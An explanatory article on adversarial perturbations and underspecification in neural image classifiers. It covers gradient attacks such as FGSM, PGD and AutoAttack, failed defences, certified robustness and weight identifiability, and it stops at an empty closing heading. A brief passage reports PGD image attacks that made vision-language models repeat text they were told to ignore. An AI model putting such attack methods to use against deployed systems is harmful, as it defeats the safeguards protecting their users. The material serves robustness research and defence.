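# Adversarial perturbations, and whether training data determine a single neural network

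## Two questions about a trained classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "bus" or a digit from 0 to 9. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Two properties make them harder to trust than their test scores suggest. A carefully chosen change to an image can make the network give a wrong label, even when the change is too small for a person to notice. And many different networks fit the same training images equally well, so training could have produced a different network from the one it did.

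Both properties bear on what determines a network's weak points. If the training data determine them, every network that fits the data has the same weak points, and an attack on one network works on all. If they depend instead on chance details of the training run, two equally accurate networks fail on different inputs, and testing one reveals little about the other.

### Training, testing and adversarial perturbations

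A neural network receives an image as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss function, a formula whose value is large when the scores disagree with the correct labels and small when they agree. Gradient descent computes whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The starting weights and the order of the images are random, and one number, the random seed, determines both. After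 training, developers measure accuracy on a test set of images that come from the same source as the training set but were not used in training.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described a weakness that a test set does not reveal. For an image x, a network f and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes f(x + r) = l while keeping every pixel value in its permitted range. A small change chosen to make a trained network err is called an adversarial perturbation. Many later researchers instead set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they allow under a stated norm. Under the maximum norm, for example, no pixel value may change by more than ε.

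Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial perturbation for every image they tried, on every network they studied, using an optimisation procedure based on the network's loss. AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, labelled every perturbed picture in one display "ostrich". On handwritten digits, perturbations aimed at a particular network reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise roughly sixteen times as large made the images hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly, so size alone does not explain the effect.

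In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues asked where the blind spots come from. They tested whether the exact perturbations were a "random artifact" of differences between training runs, which they thought was a natural expectation. They took perturbed digits made against one network and fed them to others trained from scratch with different starting weights, numbers of layers or settings. They also split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. Some of the perturbed images fooled the other networks too, even across the two halves, though the rate varied a good deal from pair to pair and fell considerably when the training images were different. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the blind spots have some connection to the distribution of the data, but that the connection is not obvious, and they did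 not explain it.

Their first guess was reasonable, because training really does leave a great deal open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the word underspecification for the condition in which a training procedure can return many predictors with equally good performance on held-out data. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has a whole line or plane of solutions and no grounds for preferring one. (Philosophers of science speak of underdetermination, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces to Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, and which in one form holds that the same evidence may confirm rival theories.)

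### An example with two weights

A classifier with two weights can show how the two properties are connected. It takes a point (x₁, x₂), computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and outputs + if the score is positive and − if it is negative. The training set consists of (1, 0), labelled +, and (−1, 0), labelled −. Suppose x₂ is unrelated to the correct label, although the training set doesn't show this.

The weights A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 10) both give a score of 1 on the point (1, 0) and −1 on the point (−1, 0). Any loss that depends only on these outputs is therefore the same for A and B.

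B's decision boundary (the line where the score is zero) is nevertheless much closer to the data than A's. The distance from a point x to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. At (1, 0) this distance is 1 for A and 1/√101, or about 0.0995, for B. Adding (0, −0.2) moves the point to (1, −0.2). A's score is still 1, so it still classifies the point as +. B's score becomes 1 − 2 = −1, so it now classifies the point as −, which makes the change an adversarial perturbation for B.

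Gradient descent does not favour A or B. The gradient from each training point is a multiple of the point itself, and both points have zero as their second coordinate, so w₂ keeps whatever value the random seed gave it. Adding any number of training points along the horizontal axis would not change this, but a single extra point at (1, −0.2), labelled +, would rule out B. A mild penalty on large weights, a common addition to the loss, would also rule out B, since it shrinks w₂ towards zero and leaves a classifier close to A for any seed.

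The example is artificial in that real data vary at least slightly in every direction. But if x₂ typically differed from zero by 0.01, B's scores would typically change by only 0.1. That is too little to flip an answer, so A and B would still have the same accuracy on an ordinary test set.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proved the general version for linear classifiers. They measure vulnerability by the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each point to the class with the closer average. (In the example, A is the nearest-centroid classifier, and B deviates from it by about 84 degrees.) If the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data vary little, vulnerability can grow without limit while performance stays the same. In their experiments, the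 tilt came from overfitting. With a weak penalty on the weights, the classifier fitted peculiarities of the training sample. Overfitting is a different cause from the random seed, and two classifiers that overfit the same sample could well tilt the same way, so boundary tilting alone is compatible with either answer about where weak points come from.

### Three ways for networks to differ

"Many networks fit the data" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for adversarial perturbations.

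- **Different weights, same function.** Reorder the neurons in a hidden layer (any layer before the last), reorder the connected weights to match, and the network computes exactly what it did before. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, notes that a layer of k neurons therefore has k! equivalent arrangements, which for ten neurons is already 3,628,800. This is a weight symmetry. Since the function is unchanged, every adversarial perturbation for one arrangement works on all the others.
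- **Different functions, same outputs on the data.** This is the case of A and B. The networks agree on every available example and part ways elsewhere, possibly very close by. No accuracy figure computed on those examples can separate them.
- **Different outputs, same accuracy.** Two networks may each misclassify 5 test images out of 100, but not the same 5. If the two sets of errors have no image in common, the networks disagree on 10 images while their scores are equal. The usual name for such disagreement is predictive multiplicity. Unlike the case of A and B, it shows up as soon as someone compares the answers image by image.

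The idea that many different models can perform about equally well on the same data is older than modern deep learning. Breiman (2001), a statistician, called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. He reported training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting each time from new random weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima of the loss, each of which gave a different picture of the data, with about equal test error.

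Later work turned the effect into a set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the class of models being considered, L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a tolerance that the researcher picks. (Many papers write the tolerance as ε, which can be confused with the perturbation budget.) If the loss is the share of training points misclassified, A and B both have zero loss and belong to the set even at θ = 0.

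The size of a Rashomon set depends on how much worse a model can perform and still be included. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1 to 3% drop in accuracy as typical, in work that focuses on simple models such as decision trees. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures the tolerance from a chosen reference model instead of the best one. Semenova and colleagues define their set over functions, so copies of a network that differ only in the order of their neurons count once. Models in the same Rashomon set can still differ in robustness, because the distances from inputs to their decision boundaries can be very different.

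Parikh sorts the causes of this multiplicity by what would remove them. Some causes are statistical, such as a small or noisy sample, and more data would shrink the set. Others are structural, like the free weight w₂ in the example, and remain however much data of the same kind is added. The rest are procedural and come from choices made in training, including the random starting point. These causes easily combine, as in the example, where the data leave w₂ undetermined and the seed then sets its value.

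### Shared defects and run-dependent defects

D'Amour and colleagues contrast two explanations for a classifier's failures that can be tested against each other. One is a conflict between the training data and the task. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helps predict the label in the training set and in any test set from the same source, so a network must use it to reach the best possible test accuracy. Retraining with a new seed doesn't change this, so on this explanation, networks trained identically except for the seed should all show the same defects.

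Underspecification predicts something else. The data allow a network without the defect, but neither the loss nor the test set distinguishes it from its rivals, and incidental choices such as the seed decide which one comes out. Defects should then vary from run to run. (D'Amour and colleagues call the conflict between data and task a "structural" failure. Parikh uses the same word for multiplicity that more data cannot cure, which is nearly the opposite situation.)

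The obvious experiment with adversarial perturbations is to make one against one network and try it on independently trained networks, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Every network has weak points, but they may not be the same ones. Even a shared weak point need not come from the data, because separately trained networks usually have the same architecture and training method. Changing only the seed cannot rule out those causes, so it matters that Szegedy and colleagues also changed the number of layers and the training images. Their two halves of MNIST still came from one source, so "the data" here has to mean the kind of data rather than the particular images.

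A theoretical result from D'Amour and colleagues strongly suggests that a network's adversarial weaknesses depend on its training run. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights stay at their random starting values and only the second layer is trained. As the network and the data set grow together, two such networks with independent random weights reach indistinguishable error on ordinary data. But adding a small constant shift to the inputs, chosen against one network, roughly triples that network's error and hardly affects the other's. A and B behave the same way, though the model in this result is much larger. The result probably overstates how independent real networks are, because their first layers are trained and can learn the same patterns.

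Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in random seed, stopping each one once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes the network's classification, on 100 test images per network. For perturbations of up to 0.007 in the maximum norm, the verifier succeeded on 54.3% of images on average. The standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. Networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other half, so the differences come from the networks rather than from the choice of images.

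The networks differ less than the 28.9-point spread suggests. The average success rate falls from 81.6% to 22.3% as the budget rises from 0.006 to 0.008, so a difference of about 0.001 in how far a network's boundaries lie from the data is enough to produce the whole spread. The verifier was also limited to five minutes per image, so a missing proof does not establish that a perturbation exists. Still, the seed plainly affects how easily a network can be verified, and the effect does not show up in test accuracy.

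Other properties of the boundary seem steadier. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports a search, in MNIST networks trained with five seeds, for the directions in which an adversarial perturbation can push each image. The number of directions found varied only slightly from seed to seed, but the directions themselves can still differ. In the two-weight example, A and B each have exactly one direction that leads straight from (1, 0) to the boundary, and the two directions are 84 degrees apart.

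## How adversarial perturbations are found and robustness is measured

For the two-weight classifier, a short formula gives the distance to the decision boundary. A neural network's boundary has no such formula, so finding an adversarial perturbation requires a search procedure, called an attack. Training computes how the loss on a fixed image responds to each weight. Most attacks use the same method to compute how the loss responds to each pixel value, with the weights held fixed.

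### Two forms of the problem

The first form is the smallest-change problem of Szegedy and colleagues, for a network f, an image x and a wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

Finding the smallest change r to an input x that makes a network give it the label l is hard to do exactly. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" instead minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), which is small when the change is small and the network favours l, and searched for a value of the constant c at which the network gave that label.

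The second form fixes the perturbation budget ε and looks for the most damaging change δ within it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, and any other label counts as an error. The loss L replaces the error because it rises gradually as the network's confidence in the correct label falls, which can guide a search, whereas the label itself either changes or doesn't. The first form gives a distance for each image, while the second gives a yes-or-no result at a chosen budget, which is easier to average into a score.

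Finding adversarial perturbations and measuring robustness both depend on how one measures the size of a change. The L2 norm, written ‖·‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary length. The L∞ norm, or maximum norm, is the largest change to any single value. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual limit on a perturbation is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which lets every value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

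A change that uses this whole budget on every value has an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. Switching one colour value from 0 to 1 has an L2 norm of only 1, but its L∞ norm is almost 32 times the budget. The L∞ budget allows faint changes spread over the whole picture, while an L2 budget also allows a strong change in one spot. A network that withstands changes within one of these budgets may therefore fail on changes within the other.

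### From one gradient step to many

The simplest attack on the second form takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

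For classifier B, with weights (1, 10), the method moves the point (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1) when ε is 0.1. The score becomes 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the label flips. For A, with weights (1, 0), the second coordinate has no effect on the loss, so the method moves the point only to (0.9, 0). The score falls from 1 to 0.9, and the label doesn't change.

For a linear classifier, this step is exactly the worst-case perturbation within an L∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε = 0.25 to a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the perturbed digits because nearly all the pixels in the originals are black or white. A neural network is only roughly linear, but one network misclassified 89.4% of digits perturbed by the same single step, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

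Because a network's gradient changes as the input moves, one long step can head in a direction that stops being useful halfway. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y)))

The search starts from a random δ₀ within the budget, and α is the step size. The projection, proj, brings the perturbation back inside the budget after each step. For the L∞ norm, it clips each entry, so an entry above ε becomes ε and an entry below −ε becomes −ε. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. A typical setting is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used during training in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used 40 steps to measure robustness.

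### Why random noise misses the weakness

A linear score over 3,072 inputs shows how much the direction of a change matters. Adding δ to the image changes the score w·x by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change to its input. Suppose the weights have mean absolute size m and each input may move by ε = 8/255. In the worst case every input moves in the direction that its weight makes harmful, all 3,072 terms add up, and the score shifts by

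ε × m × n = 8/255 × m × 3072 ≈ 96m

Now let each input move by the same 8/255 but up or down at random. Positive and negative terms largely cancel. The average shift is zero, and if all weights are equally large, its standard deviation is

ε × m × √n = 8/255 × m × √3072 ≈ 1.7m

(Unequal weights make this figure somewhat larger.) The two changes have the same size in both norms, but the worst-case change has about 55 times the effect. If an image's score lies 20m from the boundary, an attacker can cross it with about a fifth of the budget, while random signs at full budget would need a shift of more than eleven standard deviations. With two inputs instead of 3,072, the worst case would be only √2 times the random shift. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this accumulation of tiny effects is the main reason adversarial perturbations exist.

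Experiments on real networks agree with the arithmetic. The noisy digits of Szegedy and colleagues were an early sign, and Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made a more systematic comparison in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into its 45 possible two-class tasks, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a network for each. In most tasks, a gradient attack succeeded on over 80% of the images that the network had classified correctly. For each of those images, they tried 2,000 random changes with the same L2 norm as the smallest successful change they had found. In every task, at least one of the 2,000 worked on at most 0.26% of the images. At five times the norm, the figure typically stayed below 5%.

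Sutton and colleagues also proved that an accurate classifier can behave like this in a simplified setting. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, with centres a distance 2s apart and a flat boundary midway between them. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its equator, so almost every point sits at a distance of about s from the boundary, and a push slightly longer than s, straight towards the boundary, changes the label. A push of length at most d in a random direction succeeds with probability no greater than

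(1 − (s / (1 + d))²)^(n/2)

If s = 0.05 and d = 0.5, the random push can be ten times as long as the typical distance to the boundary. For a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels, n is 196,608 and the bound is below 10⁻⁴⁷. For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072 and the bound is a much weaker 0.18 or so, which makes the experiments better evidence at that size.

A developer who tests a classifier by adding noise to its inputs will usually miss its weakness to adversarial perturbations. Sutton and colleagues found that training on noisy images hardly reduced the share of images open to attack, and that strong noise considerably reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

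### Training on attacked images

The standard defence, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. It replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for all the network's weights. In practice, training alternates between the inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation, which is the trainer's. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The new weights have new weak points, so the next batch needs fresh perturbations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

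The two-weight example shows the effect of the inner maximum. The worst L∞ change lowers a linear classifier's score for the correct label by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. At ε = 0.2, A's score on (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.8, while B's falls from 1 to 1 − 0.2 × 11 = −1.2. A and B have the same ordinary loss on the two training points, but B's adversarial loss is much higher, and reducing it pushes w₂ towards zero. Adversarial training thus adds the assumption, absent from the examples alone, that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget.

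An early version of adversarial training, by Goodfellow and colleagues, gave equal weight to ordinary digits and digits perturbed with their one-step method. It cut the error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise instead. The error rate was 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel up or down by ε, and 90.4% when it was spread evenly between −ε and ε, so random noise helped little, if at all. The 17.9% figure is only for the attack used in training, and a stronger search might have caused more errors.

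### A guarantee from noise

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing can prove that a classifier is robust, but the proof applies only to a modified version of the original classifier. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing framework by an independent researcher, credits Cohen and colleagues (2019) with establishing the method for the L2 norm.

The smoothed classifier g runs the original network on many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and outputs the most frequent label. Suppose that label wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than

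R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change g's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the normal distribution lies. The guarantee holds because shifting the image a short distance only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the winning share cannot suddenly collapse.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. An L∞ change of ε can have an L2 norm of up to 55.4ε on a CIFAR-10 image, so this radius covers L∞ changes up to about 2.7/255, a third of the usual budget. The program must also estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical and each image requires many runs of the network. Averaging the network's answers over random noise produces a classifier whose answer provably changes slowly, even though random noise is a poor way to search for adversarial perturbations.

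### AutoAttack and the defences that failed

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and measure the share of images on which all of them fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might still succeed. The share of images that a verifier proves safe is a lower bound.

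The usual test of robustness is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size and use different losses. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and needs no gradients. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than published in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their AutoAttack results, and each score applies to one trained set of weights.

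Published defences had a poor record even before AutoAttack. Many made the gradient useless but left the network vulnerable, a failure known as gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. For example, a defence might round each pixel value before passing the image to the network. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started, although harmful perturbations still exist. An attacker can get around this by computing gradients with a smooth approximation of the rounding step. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues catalogued such cases and, by Talluri's account, broke seven defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations.

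Researchers were still finding this problem in 2025. Talluri describes work from that year in which Li and colleagues found gradient masking in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, under certain choices of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting. Kassis and colleagues, also in 2025, re-examined diffusion-based purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean the input before classification. Earlier tests had miscalculated the gradients through the generating model and drawn too few random samples from it. After they corrected both errors, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

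AutoAttack can also miss weak points. An attack by Guo and colleagues, built for networks in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient, outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. Proofs need checking too, since He and colleagues found bugs in three established verifiers. A good score under one kind of change may be a poor guide to robustness under others. Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, and under the worst attack the models did worse than random guessing.

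Testing a new defence properly therefore often means designing an attack for it, which takes skilled work. Carlini and colleagues tried in 2025 to automate this with language-model agents. The best agent broke 75% of defences rewritten as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in the original research code. (Talluri's review is a secondary account of all these studies, and its corpus is just nine sources.)

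### Where the scores stand

Salvatore and colleagues' comparison of 18 networks, dated March 2026, includes a standard CIFAR-10 network without any defence, which classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks do far better under attack, with one from 2020 reaching 60.04% and one from 2023 reaching 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to 73.71% in 2024, with 93.68% on unperturbed images. The comparison contains no network newer than theirs, and Salvatore and colleagues judge that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025), McDonald, Lei and colleagues also call the problem unsolved, even on a toy data set like CIFAR-10.

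ImageNet is closer to practical use, with over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which larger ImageNet networks generally reached higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its own tests of 36 ImageNet classifiers set no perturbation budget and used visible changes such as geometric masks, pasted objects and image corruptions. The attack success rate was about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower with a model ten times as large. These figures do not carry over to small worst-case perturbations, because none of the changes came from a gradient search against the network.

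Giving models more computation when they answer has provided only limited protection against adversarial images. When Zaremba and colleagues (2025) gave more computation to o1-v, an OpenAI reasoning model that accepts images, the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues found that extra computation helps mainly when the model already has some robustness. In one experiment, they told models to ignore text in a picture and used a PGD attack to try to make them repeat it. The instruction made the attack much harder on a model with extensive adversarial training, but the attack still succeeded within 300 steps on a model with none.

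### Scale and the human ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the results. One of them has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and L a loss that mixes ordinary and adversarial performance. The remaining letters are fitted constants, and B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. E remains however large they become.

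The formulas indicated that earlier record holders had used networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million weights beat an earlier one with 267 million by about one percentage point, using the same amount of computation for training. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data, and that reaching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors of the time. Both predictions extrapolate far beyond the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, and they assume the training methods of 2024.

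To find out why accuracy under attack has a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the attacked versions. The three people often mislabelled them too. Assuming people would correctly label the 7,371 images the network got right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the level at which the fitted curve flattens.

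Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers named the correct class, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something else so clearly that the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer. Arguably, the network made no mistake on these images, and the perturbation budget was too large because it let the attack change what the image showed.

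Three labellers from one team are a small sample, and their labels don't show how people would do against perturbations designed to fool people. The two 90% figures could also match partly by luck, since one is an extrapolation and the other depends on an assumption about 7,371 images that nobody labelled. Even by this lenient count, 1,902 of the network's 2,629 failures are genuine errors. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

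## How many weight settings fit the same data

AutoAttack tests the robustness of one trained set of weights, but training could have produced many others. Different sets of weights can compute the same function, in which case the same adversarial perturbations fool them all. A measure of how much the data determine the network must therefore count these sets as one.

### Different weights, identical function

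Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer is the simplest weight symmetry. A layer of 64 neurons has 64! orderings, about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹. If a network has several hidden layers, each can be reordered independently, so the numbers of orderings multiply.

Another symmetry comes from the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, a common choice for the non-linear function inside each neuron. It leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). For any positive number c, ReLU(ct) = c · ReLU(t). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) defines this operation for networks of any depth, with a separate c for every hidden neuron.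 Since c can be any positive number, rescaling produces a continuous family of equivalent settings, with one free dimension per hidden neuron.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to check both symmetries:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x + 4)

Rescale the neuron on the left by c = 10 and swap the two neurons:

g(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(−x + 4) + 0.3 · ReLU(20x − 10)

At x = 2, f gives 3 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 10, and g gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 10. Both give 2 at x = 0 and 27 at x = 5. They are the same function, even though each of the six parameters in f differs from the one in the same position in g.

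### When the function determines the weights

Networks could have other, less obvious symmetries. An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which a network's function determines its weights up to the known symmetries. Stock and Gribonval trace such results to the 1990s, when Fefferman proved one for deep networks that use the smooth tanh function instead of the ReLU.

In *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) proved a version for ReLU networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer. Two such networks with the same number of layers and of neurons in each layer have the same weights, up to reordering and positive rescaling, if they give the same outputs on a region Ω of the input space and both meet four conditions there. The networks then also agree everywhere outside Ω.

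The proof recovers the weights from the creases in the network's function. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of the input space, and its slope changes along creases where some neuron switches on or off. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the crease lies on the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space). This hyperplane determines the weights w and the bias b up to a common factor. Once the first layer is known, the same argument applies to the next layer, and so on to the output.

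The four conditions, which must hold in every hidden layer, make the creases readable:

- The neurons' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent. A layer therefore cannot have more neurons than the layer before it.
- Every neuron switches on or off somewhere inside the region where the function is known.
- The switch affects the output, so the later layers do not ignore it.
- The creases made by later layers do not contain a complete hyperplane within the region, which one could mistake for the crease of an earlier neuron.

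When a condition fails, quite different weights can give the same outputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show this for the independence condition with three neurons on two inputs:

ReLU(2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

The three sums inside the brackets always add up to zero. Since ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t, reversing the sign of all the incoming weights leaves the total unchanged. Reordering and positive rescaling cannot produce this sign reversal, so it is an extra symmetry of this network.

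Their example for the condition on switching is closer to the problem of adversarial perturbations. The network ReLU(x + a) − a returns x whenever x is at least −a. If the known inputs are all 1 or above, every positive value of a fits them perfectly, because the network's only crease, at x = −a, lies outside their range. At x = −5, however, the network returns −1 if a = 1 and −5 if a = 10.

If no layer is wider than the one before it, almost every choice of weights satisfies the independence condition. The requirement on Ω is much harder to meet in practice, because Ω must contain a solid region of the input space, and no finite list of images does. Knowing the function only approximately constrains the weights even less. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that, for practically every activation function in use, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs shrink uniformly towards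 zero while all the weight settings that produce them grow without limit. Two networks can therefore compute almost the same function even when no reordering or rescaling brings their weights close together.

### What a finite training set leaves open

Finite data can determine a ReLU network's weights locally, up to rescaling. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) calls a network locally identifiable from a sample if every sufficiently close weight setting with the same outputs on that sample is a positively rescaled copy. The paper gives a test that a computer can run. First, one outgoing weight per hidden neuron is fixed to remove the freedom to rescale. The test then computes the derivative of each output on each sample input with respect to each remaining weight. If the matrix of these derivatives has full rank, meaning that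 no combined change of the remaining weights leaves all the outputs fixed to first order, the network is locally identifiable.

Full rank needs at least as many measured outputs as free weights and biases. Consider a CIFAR-10 classifier with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. It has 3,072 × 64 + 64 × 10 + 10 = 197,258 free parameters once rescaling is removed. Each image yields ten scores, so at least 19,726 images are needed, and the 50,000 in the training set could be enough. With 512 hidden neurons the count rises to 1,577,994, and the test would need about 157,800 images. (Too few measurements rule out this test, and the paper describes the count as the generally believed condition for identifiability.)

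Even this comparison overstates how much the training data constrain the weights, because it assumes that the exact scores the network should produce are known. A training label specifies only which score should be highest, and many different sets of scores satisfy that. Local identifiability also does not rule out a distant weight setting that fits the sample equally well.

A neural network can fit its training data perfectly even when the labels are random. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, so that a picture of a truck might be labeled a frog, and trained standard image classifiers in the usual way. The networks still reached zero training error, but they did no better than chance on test images because the random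 labels were unrelated to what the training images showed. One of the networks had about 1.65 million weights, or 33 for every training image.

The same paper contains a short proof that a small network can memorise any labels. For any n distinct inputs with d values each, there is a direction a in which the projections zᵢ = a·xᵢ all differ. If the inputs are numbered in order of increasing projection, thresholds can be placed so that b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ and so on. The j-th neuron of the hidden layer computes ReLU(a·x − bⱼ), so only the first neuron is on for the first input, only the first two for the second, and so on. The outgoing weights can therefore be solved for one at a time to give any desired outputs. The construction uses d numbers for a, n thresholds and n outgoing weights, or 2n + d in all. For the CIFAR-10 training set that is 103,072, which is small by current standards.

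Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels, and the networks again fitted the training set. Suppose 40,000 images keep their correct labels and 10,000 receive wrong ones. A network that fits all 50,000 labels classifies the 40,000 correctly and the 10,000 incorrectly. If the 40,000 had been the whole training set, this network would fit it perfectly and still misclassify the other 10,000 images. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how a network behaves on new images from zero training error alone. Ordinary training on correct labels does not produce such networks, so the more relevant question is how much the networks it does produce vary.

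### One solution in many disguises

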